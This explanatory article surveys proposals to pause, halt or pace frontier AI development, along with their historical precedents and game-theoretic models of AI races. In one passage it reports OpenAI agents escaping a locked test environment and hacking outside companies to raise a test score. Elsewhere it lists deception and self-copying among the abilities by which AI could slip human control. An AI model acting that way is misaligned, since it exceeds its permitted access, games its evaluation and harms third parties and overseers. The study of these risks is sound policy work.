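# Proposals to Pause or Halt Advanced AI Development, and Ways to Reduce an AI Arms Race

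## What it means to pause AI, and why rivals find it hard

Proposals to pause or halt advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask companies and governments to stop, slow or forbid some of the work that makes AI systems more capable. Supporters mostly want time for researchers to learn how to keep such systems under human control and for laws to catch up. Opponents argue that a pause would delay cures and wealth, or that it could not last. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), most criticism makes the second argument, that each country has a reason to carry on whatever everyone might gain by stopping together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The statement says that each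 company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models built so far. To make one, a company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of data, the training procedure changes the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to what the developers want. Later training rewards the model for following instructions, writing working software or finishing long tasks.

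Advanced AI runs on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives 12 months as the shortest planned construction time for a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, though one frontier facility was built in around four. Engineers measure the effort of training a model as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this total "a key determinant of model capabilities".

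AI progress also depends on research ideas. Better algorithms or data get more capability out of the same chips, so developers could still make progress under a limit on hardware alone, as the treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns. Finke argues that even a compute cap (a legal or agreed upper limit on training compute) set below the amount developers commonly use would not pause AI, because data and algorithms would go on improving. Ideas are also harder to monitor than data centers. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that as algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes a limit becomes increasingly potent.

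Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. One route to it is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. If each generation speeds up the making of the next, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. AI already does some of this work. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. This makes a pause harder to design, because it shortens the time available and because AI that invents more efficient algorithms could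 make up for a shortage of chips.

People might lose control of such systems because developers shape a model's behaviour through training but cannot reliably confirm what goals the training has produced. Roussel and colleagues list the abilities that could turn a bad goal into a disaster: deceiving, manipulating or coercing people, and copying or improving itself beyond human control. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed a mild case in which its own agents had escaped a locked test environment. According to Axios, they reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could have done catastrophic damage.

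Researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. That is a startling share for any industry, though about half or more of the researchers put the chance below 10%.

### Four things a proposal has to settle

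People who call for a "pause" may disagree about nearly everything else, starting with what should stop. A ban on deployment, the release of a model to users, protects the public from misuse but lets the developer keep building in private. That is little help if the danger starts before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A ban on training would apply earlier. Limits on research would also cover better algorithms, but they would require policing ideas. Limits on making chips or building data centres work slowly, but they apply to physical things that inspectors can see.

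A pause can range from a temporary stop, like the one OpenAI imposed on its own training after the July breach, to a stop with no end date. The related question of what conditions must be met before development resumes has had much less attention than the restrictions themselves. Finke finds a trade-off among the options. A fixed end date is easy to check and has good precedent in treaties, but the date has no connection to the danger, and developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to speed up their work. Progress in safety research is a much better measure of whether it is safe to resume, but it leaves much more room for dispute. Other possible conditions are expert agreement, a quiet period without AI accidents, and the creation of a single international AI project. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed includes a test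 that would end the treaty once passed. He recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

Some proposals also set conditions that trigger restrictions. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an "if-then commitment" as one that names a "tripwire" capability in advance, such as expertise in weapons of mass destruction, and requires a developer whose model reaches it to add protections. *Coordinated Pausing* extends the idea to a group of companies. Whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once they are notified. They resume only after putting safety precautions in place. Carlsmith calls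 stopping progress under any such scheme "red-lighting" and approving further progress "green-lighting". He expects green-lighting to be harder between countries, since it is difficult to judge another country's model without seeing the algorithms behind it.

Finally, proposals differ in whom they bind. A single cautious company can act immediately without anyone's permission. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until its rivals catch up. Amodei's plan has three steps. Anthropic alone has committed to the first, which is to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside the company. The second is coordination among companies in democracies, and the third is a global arrangement that includes authoritarian governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of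 Artificial Superintelligence* treats the global step as essential, on the grounds that anyone who builds superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone.

The four main kinds of proposal differ as follows.

| Term | What it restrains | For how long | What allows a restart | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A defined kind of AI development, often the training of larger models | A set time, or until a condition is met | The date or condition in the agreement | Anyone from one company to all countries |
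| Halt | Usually all frontier development | No planned end date | A judgement that the danger has passed | In most versions, all countries |
| Prohibition | Building a defined kind of AI, such as superintelligence; other AI work continues | As long as the law stands | Repeal, or a condition in the law | Everyone under the law or treaty |
| Pacing | The rate of progress; development continues | As long as safety work needs time to keep up | No restart needed; the permitted rate can rise | One company, an industry or all countries |

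Real proposals blur these categories. The 2023 open letter that made the idea famous asked for a six-month pause. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition to last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Pacing is the term readers most often need to distinguish from the others. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

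### Which race?

"AI arms race" can mean armies adopting AI for drones, cyberattacks or choosing targets, or it can mean the competition to build the most capable AI, in which each side fears it will lose the lead if it is cautious. Proposals to pause or halt AI are about the second, which is what "AI race" means from here on.

Military AI and superintelligence are connected, because the usual argument for racing to build superintelligence is that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Even so, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) recommends separate agreements for the two. Military and civilian uses of ordinary AI are nearly impossible to tell apart and will soon be everywhere, so inspectors with enough access to police the military uses would also see much that states want to keep secret. A project to build superintelligence would be easier to detect because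 it would need the very largest data centres. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Automated AI research makes the second possibility more likely than it seemed when they wrote.

Companies and countries are in separate races to develop AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete for customers, investors and staff. If none of them is willing to slow down first, a government can require them all to slow down at once. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, considers this a standard job of the state and is comparatively optimistic about it.

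No such authority exists between countries. The main rivals are the United States and China, as Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) notes, and in July 2026 Finke put the American lead at around seven months. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could choose to race while fully aware of the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, it will build, since 10% is less than 20%, even though it is risking everyone's survival. The race could also do harm before anyone builds a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely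 to end in war.

International competition also weakens the case for restraint at home. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone. A law that could end the race between American companies would still leave the US competing with China. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

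### Two pictures of the same choice

Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", and Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the US policy research organisation RAND, used the term in the title of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The thought experiment came from RAND in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells a version in which two captured partners in crime must each decide whether to betray the other or stay silent.

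The two prisoners could instead be two AI developers or two countries. Each can race or hold back, and the numbers show how good each result is for each side.

| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a side scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the scores are 2 and 1. Both sides therefore race and score 2 each, though each would score 3 if both held back. Promises to hold back do not help, because each side gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other will keep its own.

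If racing is dangerous enough, two of the numbers change. Joint restraint rises to 4, and racing alone falls to 3, since the winner may lose control of what it has built. A side that expects its rival to hold back now does best by holding back too, while a side that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, which gives it 2 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. Joint restraint and joint racing can both last, and which one comes about depends on what each side expects of the other.

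With the payoffs in the table, holding back is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The required level of trust falls as the stakes rise. Katzke and Futerman's illustration gives each side 10 for joint restraint and 1 for a race, with 2 and 0 when the sides choose differently. If the 2 goes to the lone racer, as their description of the game requires, a chance of about 11% that the rival will hold back is enough.

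The main question is whether the danger really changes the numbers in this way. In Carlsmith's example, a country believes that humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and a 60% chance if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, the country should rush too. But if the risk would fall to 10% with both sides going slowly, then rushing alone would add 40 percentage points, and few benefits of winning would justify that. This conclusion depends mostly on the 10% figure. If a joint slowdown cut the risk only to 48%, the country might well prefer to accept the extra risk and win. So whether a pause could last depends partly on how much safer it would make AI.

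The remedy depends on which of the two games describes the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to make racing less attractive, through penalties or force, and inspectors must assume that each party will cheat whenever it can. In a stag hunt, the parties need reassurance. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections can then be far from perfect, because a state has no motive to cheat unless it believes the other is cheating. What states say also matters more. Carlsmith points out that a country may cause the race it predicts if it announces that its rivals will obviously defect and races on that basis.

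Several authors are more hopeful about cooperation. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the claim that "if we don't build it, they will". Root (2026) models the race formally in a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman are more confident, but their conclusion assumes that governments are rational and understand what superintelligence would mean. Carlsmith is more guarded, and describes a case worse than either game. A leader who thinks the risk of losing control is imaginary will race no matter what others do, and would not even want an agreement under which everyone slowed down. Inspections and reassurance would not sway such a leader, so others would have to change the leader's mind or make the consequences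 of racing too severe.

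## Calls for restraint before 2023

### Butler, Good and Weizenbaum

People proposed giving up machines long before anyone could build an intelligent one. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines, selected for their usefulness to humans, were evolving much faster than animals. He predicted that they would eventually rule people, who would live under them as dogs and horses live under people, probably in some comfort. He called for every machine to be destroyed immediately. If anyone thought this impossible, he wrote, that proved "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

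The letter is at least half a joke, since it also imagines two steam engines having offspring. But the last point is serious. If people come to depend on machines gradually, they may lose the ability to stop before they see a reason to.

A century later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good wrote that human survival depended on building it early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), by 1998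 Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to some uses of computers even if they stayed under control. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how much people read into it. The book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that there are tasks computers should not do, however well they might do them. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become, but argued that machine psychotherapy would teach patients to regard themselves as objects. Weizenbaum compared it to lobotomy, which also "cures"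 some disorders but harms the patient.

In the book, Weizenbaum asked researchers to renounce projects that attack life itself or replace human respect and love, as well as projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. Buchanan (1976), a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that the side-effects test would rule out research on energy, transport and almost anything else of interest. Weizenbaum wanted each researcher to obey an "inner voice". Buchanan answered that nobody can hear another person's conscience, so knowing that a scientist consulted one does not make the public safer.

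### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists had recently tried a more collective form of restraint by pausing some of their research. Later AI proposals often cite this pause as the Asilomar moratorium, although the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, ended it.

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In 1973 scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics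 or new toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. It also advised caution with other animal DNA. Other research in molecular biology continued as before.

Researchers appear to have kept to the voluntary pause for the seven months it lasted. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and replaced it with a system that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. For some work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, issued guidelines that bound the scientists it funded. It relaxed them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

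Almost none of the conditions that made this work hold for AI. The biologists were a small group living largely on public grants, so their funder could enforce the rules, whereas AI companies raise their own money. The biologists gave up only a short list of experiments, not the main line of progress in their field. They also had a plausible way to make the work safe within months by using weakened bacteria, which, unlike OpenAI's agents in July 2026, do not look for a way out of the laboratory.

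The biologists were competing for scientific credit rather than national power. The moratorium made no difference where a government saw military value in the research. During those years, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the question to a wide audience with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in Wired in April 2000. The essay was about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. Joy warned that all three might produce things that copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and government laboratories, but these technologies would require mostly knowledge, which companies were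 pursuing for profit. Joy expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

Joy considered two other ways to avoid the dangers. He thought settling space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the settlers. Defensive shields would take too long to build and could be as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. The only option he saw left was "relinquishment", or limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge.

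Joy's essay anticipates much of the later debate about AI treaties. He feared an arms race above all, because it is very hard to end once it has begun. He expected that compliance would be harder to check the more forbidden work resembled permitted work, and that inspections would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He thought scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report violations.

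Joy cited the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. The United States gave them up unilaterally, reasoning that they were expensive to invent but would then be easy for others to copy, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Joy called this a "shining example", which is too generous, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union signed it while running the secret programme described above. The United States could withstand such cheating because it still had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up superintelligence might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

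The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and had helped to inspire them, but in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of miniaturisation across all of industry, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. Abandoning whole fields, he wrote, would be "economic suicide" and would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

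The philosopher Max More opposed even Kurzweil's narrow bans in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that a partial agreement would disarm only the responsible people who complied. He wanted open societies to speed up development and build defences first. More also thought relinquishment wrong in itself, since billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the abandoned research might have cured.

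MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* objected that nobody can judge in advance which technologies to forgo, and argued that nothing in research at the time would lead to intelligent machines. The second claim now looks weak, but the first has held up better. Joy thought that molecular "assemblers", nanotechnology's all-purpose factories, would probably become possible within 20 years, and they did not. A broad ban in 2000 would have stopped much harmless nanotechnology.

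The warning about underground work is strongest for research that needs only a modest laboratory, and weaker for frontier AI as long as developers need huge data centres full of specialised chips.

### Changing the order of arrival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. For example, vaccines and diagnostic tests should come before engineered diseases. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) conjectured that if science continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. Even if that is true, delaying a dangerous technology by a few years could matter enormously if a defence arrives in the meantime.

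Applied to AI, this means that research on controlling AI should advance faster than research on making it more capable. Researchers could act on this idea without opposing anyone, which made it far more comfortable than relinquishment. But the two kinds of research are hard to separate. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. The idea also leaves open which technologies should come first. Bostrom thought it might be safer for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people manage nanotechnology. This is a reason to speed up AI development.

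### Letters, principles and talk of a race

The Future of Life Institute's first open letter, in January 2015, called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" but did not ask anyone to slow down. Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. A second letter that July called for a ban, but only on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. It warned of an arms race in military AI and did not address the race for general AI capability.

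In January 2017 the institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met, and they agreed on 23 principles. The one on race avoidance asked teams to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, leaders of rival laboratories, signed the principles. A 2013 mathematical model had already shown competing teams skimping on safety. But the principles did not define corner-cutting or include any monitoring or penalties. OpenAI made a more specific commitment in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

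Governments had begun to talk about AI as a contest. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of a race, and of someone winning it, from the dangers of merely talking about one. People who believe they are in a race have less patience for safety work and public debate. Declaring an intention to win can also start a race, as Carlsmith warned again in 2026. The paper recommended presenting AI as a shared project for the common good. This framing could help while rivals are still unsure of each other, as in the stag hunt, but it will not reassure a government that can see its rival building data centres.

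### Why AI safety researchers did not ask for a slowdown

By 2022 people had worked on AI safety for well over a decade, but very few had publicly proposed slowing AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who ran the research group AI Impacts, collected their reasons and argued against each one. She found it odd that people willing to try designing a safe superintelligence dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious.

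Many researchers expected that a campaign to slow AI would mainly hold back the United States and the most careful companies, letting reckless ones take the lead. A worldwide agreement seemed unattainable. Some thought delay had little value, because the most useful safety work would happen just before dangerous systems arrived, or because advanced AI would reduce other risks to humanity. Grace also suspected less respectable motives, such as wanting to live long enough to enjoy the benefits of AI, or fear of looking like a Luddite.

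Personal ties mattered too. In August 2022 the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) compared AI safety to a world where oil companies and environmental activists formed one community and went to the same parties. Some of the people worried about AI worked at the companies they worried about. People who campaigned publicly might lose their friends and their influence over how those companies treated safety.

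Grace rejected the view that asking for caution was a betrayal. Many AI developers shared the concern, and the median researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 10%. People outside the field could ask for a slowdown in any case. Grace also argued that restraint was not unusual. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries had largely refrained from cloning humans, even though they had no explicit agreement. These examples show that societies often pass up valuable technologies, but few of those technologies promised a decisive advantage over a rival. Grace's list also includes nuclear weapons, which did promise such an advantage and which nine countries have.

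Grace compared three simple games as models of the race. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology, and a player who builds it loses 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, but if either player builds, there may be a catastrophe in which both lose 10.

| One player's expected result | No risk of catastrophe | 50% risk | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
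| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| This player builds alone | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With no risk of catastrophe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, it becomes a stag hunt when the risk rises above 45%, because a player no longer gains by building alone. Above 90%, building is the worse choice whether or not the rival builds.

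Grace says the numbers are invented, and the loss from extinction would surely be more than ten times the cost of building. If that loss is 100 units, the first threshold falls to about 8%, while the second stays at 90%. A modest risk could then be enough to make joint restraint stable. In these games, however, catastrophe is equally likely whoever builds the AI, and a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's will not accept that assumption.

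A more detailed model in the essay allows for such differences. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival is racing, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. The cautious side still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning without much safety. Grace concluded only that the case for racing is far from obvious, since other plausible inputs can reverse the answer.

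Grace had no firm view on which measures would work, but thought the first guess about slowing some AI research should be "a strong 'probably'". Some people in the field were receptive. *Slowing Down AI*, an index of posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, lists the essay with 551 points. An April 2022 post by the user lc, whom Grace credits with noticing a near-taboo on the subject, has 679.

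## Mathematical models of an AI race

In the simple games above, each side either races or holds back. Real developers choose how much care to take, often without knowing how far along their rivals are. Since 2013, researchers have built models that include these choices. The models cannot forecast the chance of a disaster because their inputs are invented. They can, however, show which features of a race make it dangerous.

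### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

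A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival's AI works. Enmity measures how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, and one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.3, for a score of 0.3. A follower with a capability of 0.5 can win only by choosing a safety level below 0.2. Winning is then worth almost 0.2 to the follower. Losing is worth 0.3 to a follower with no enmity, because the leader's AI has a 30% chance of working, but nothing to a follower with an enmity of 1. The follower will undercut the leader if its enmity is above one third.

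The leader expects this and also takes fewer precautions. In equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90% if enmity is 1, 80% if it is 0.5, and 0% if it is 0.1. The leader wins in all three cases, so taking fewer precautions makes the AI more dangerous without changing which team builds it.

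Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. They draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum. A higher maximum gives skill more weight, because a team can never gain more than 1 point by skimping on safety. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
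| Two teams, maximum capability 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk falls when enmity is lower or skill matters more, and it usually rises with more teams. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams can reduce the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

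Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams do not know where they stand. Such a team may well win without cutting corners, so it has a reason to be careful. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by cutting them. If all capabilities are public, a strong team that sees a rival close behind will also cut corners. But more information can sometimes reduce the risk. With enmity 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, making capabilities public lowers it from 56% to 42%.

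### Luck and secrecy

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, the "decisiveness" of the race is how strongly a higher score affects a team's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 5, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 62% of the time. At 10 it wins 73% of the time, and at 50 it almost always wins. The 2013 model is equivalent to a race with infinite decisiveness.

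More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing safety increases a team's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy helps. Making capabilities public allows rivals that are far apart to take more care over safety, but leads close rivals to take less. In one simulation with enmity 0.9, publicity made the race safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher. This explains why Armstrong and colleagues, who left out luck, found that publicity increased the danger when enmity was high.

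Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, however, publicly demonstrated Soviet capability, and the United States responded by speeding up its own satellite programme. These cases are weak evidence for the theory because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

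The paper assumed that transformative AI was decades away and that luck would still matter a great deal. If AI systems are now speeding up their own development, a small lead may be worth much more, and publishing capabilities could be riskier. However, the model leaves out agreements. Inspectors who reveal which country is ahead may also reveal whether either country is cheating, which could make joint restraint possible.

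### When better safety research backfires

In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that safety research can make a disaster more likely in a race. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology and repeatedly choose whether to deploy it or wait. The most powerful version a state can build is also its riskiest, while a less powerful version is better understood. A state that waits long enough can deploy the technology with no risk, unless its rival deploys it first.

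In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the lagging state can hold back unless it catches up. Above 20%, the leader can hold back too, and if the states draw level, both choose a less powerful and safer version. Reducing the danger from 21% to just under 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would respond by deploying riskier technology. This effect is called risk compensation.

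An advance that makes a dangerous system just safe enough to use is worrying, but larger improvements still help, because once both states are deploying their riskiest version anyway, any further gain in safety reduces the danger. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help bitter enemies, who would have deployed that version without waiting for it to become safer.

Stafford and colleagues also argue that a closer race can be less dangerous. A hostile state that is behind, but has a reasonable chance of winning with the technology it already has, may risk using it. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls. A state with little chance of winning is more likely to give up. For some of these situations, Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose that the lagging state give up one technology in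 exchange for the leader's other discoveries.

Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 prompted *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. In the pacing strategy it studies, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. The follower always races. If the companies are tied, they pause when they are slightly beyond what is known to be safe but race when they are far beyond it.

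Under the paper's main assumptions about risk, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety knowledge grows almost as fast as the companies can advance. Faster safety research alone would not end the race, because each company would slow down only if it expected the other to do the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a game of the same design by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Secrecy can help when teams choose independently how careful to be, but it does harm when each company's restraint depends on seeing the other's.

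### When regulation helps

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several collaborators have studied when a government should regulate an AI race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. In each round, a team can work safely, which costs 1 unit and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward 1.5 steps. The teams share a market worth 4 units per round, and whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000. A team that always works unsafely has a fixed chance of a setback that wipes out its winnings.

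In a race of 100 steps, the prize outweighs everything else. Reckless teams reach it 1.5 times as fast as cautious ones but may lose it to a setback. If the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%, the teams do better if all are reckless than if all are cautious. But recklessness spreads even at higher risks, up to 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%, because a team that is reckless alone wins the whole prize instead of sharing it.

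| Chance of a setback | Best for the teams together | What they tend to do | Effect of requiring safe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Harmful, because it delays the benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | Unnecessary |

With more teams, the middle range grows, and the range in which teams are careful without regulation disappears. In a much longer race, earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, and most teams work safely unless the risk is low. Under the model, it is then sometimes better to encourage them to take more risks.

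The finding that regulation does harm below 33% depends on the assumption that a disaster does little damage. In the model, a team cannot lose more than its winnings, and harm to anyone outside the race is left out. The boundaries stay the same if the racing teams share the setback. But if a disaster also caused losses worth ten times what a team would earn if every team were cautious, the 33% boundary would fall to about 4%. The case for leaving developers alone would be much weaker still for a technology that might kill everyone.

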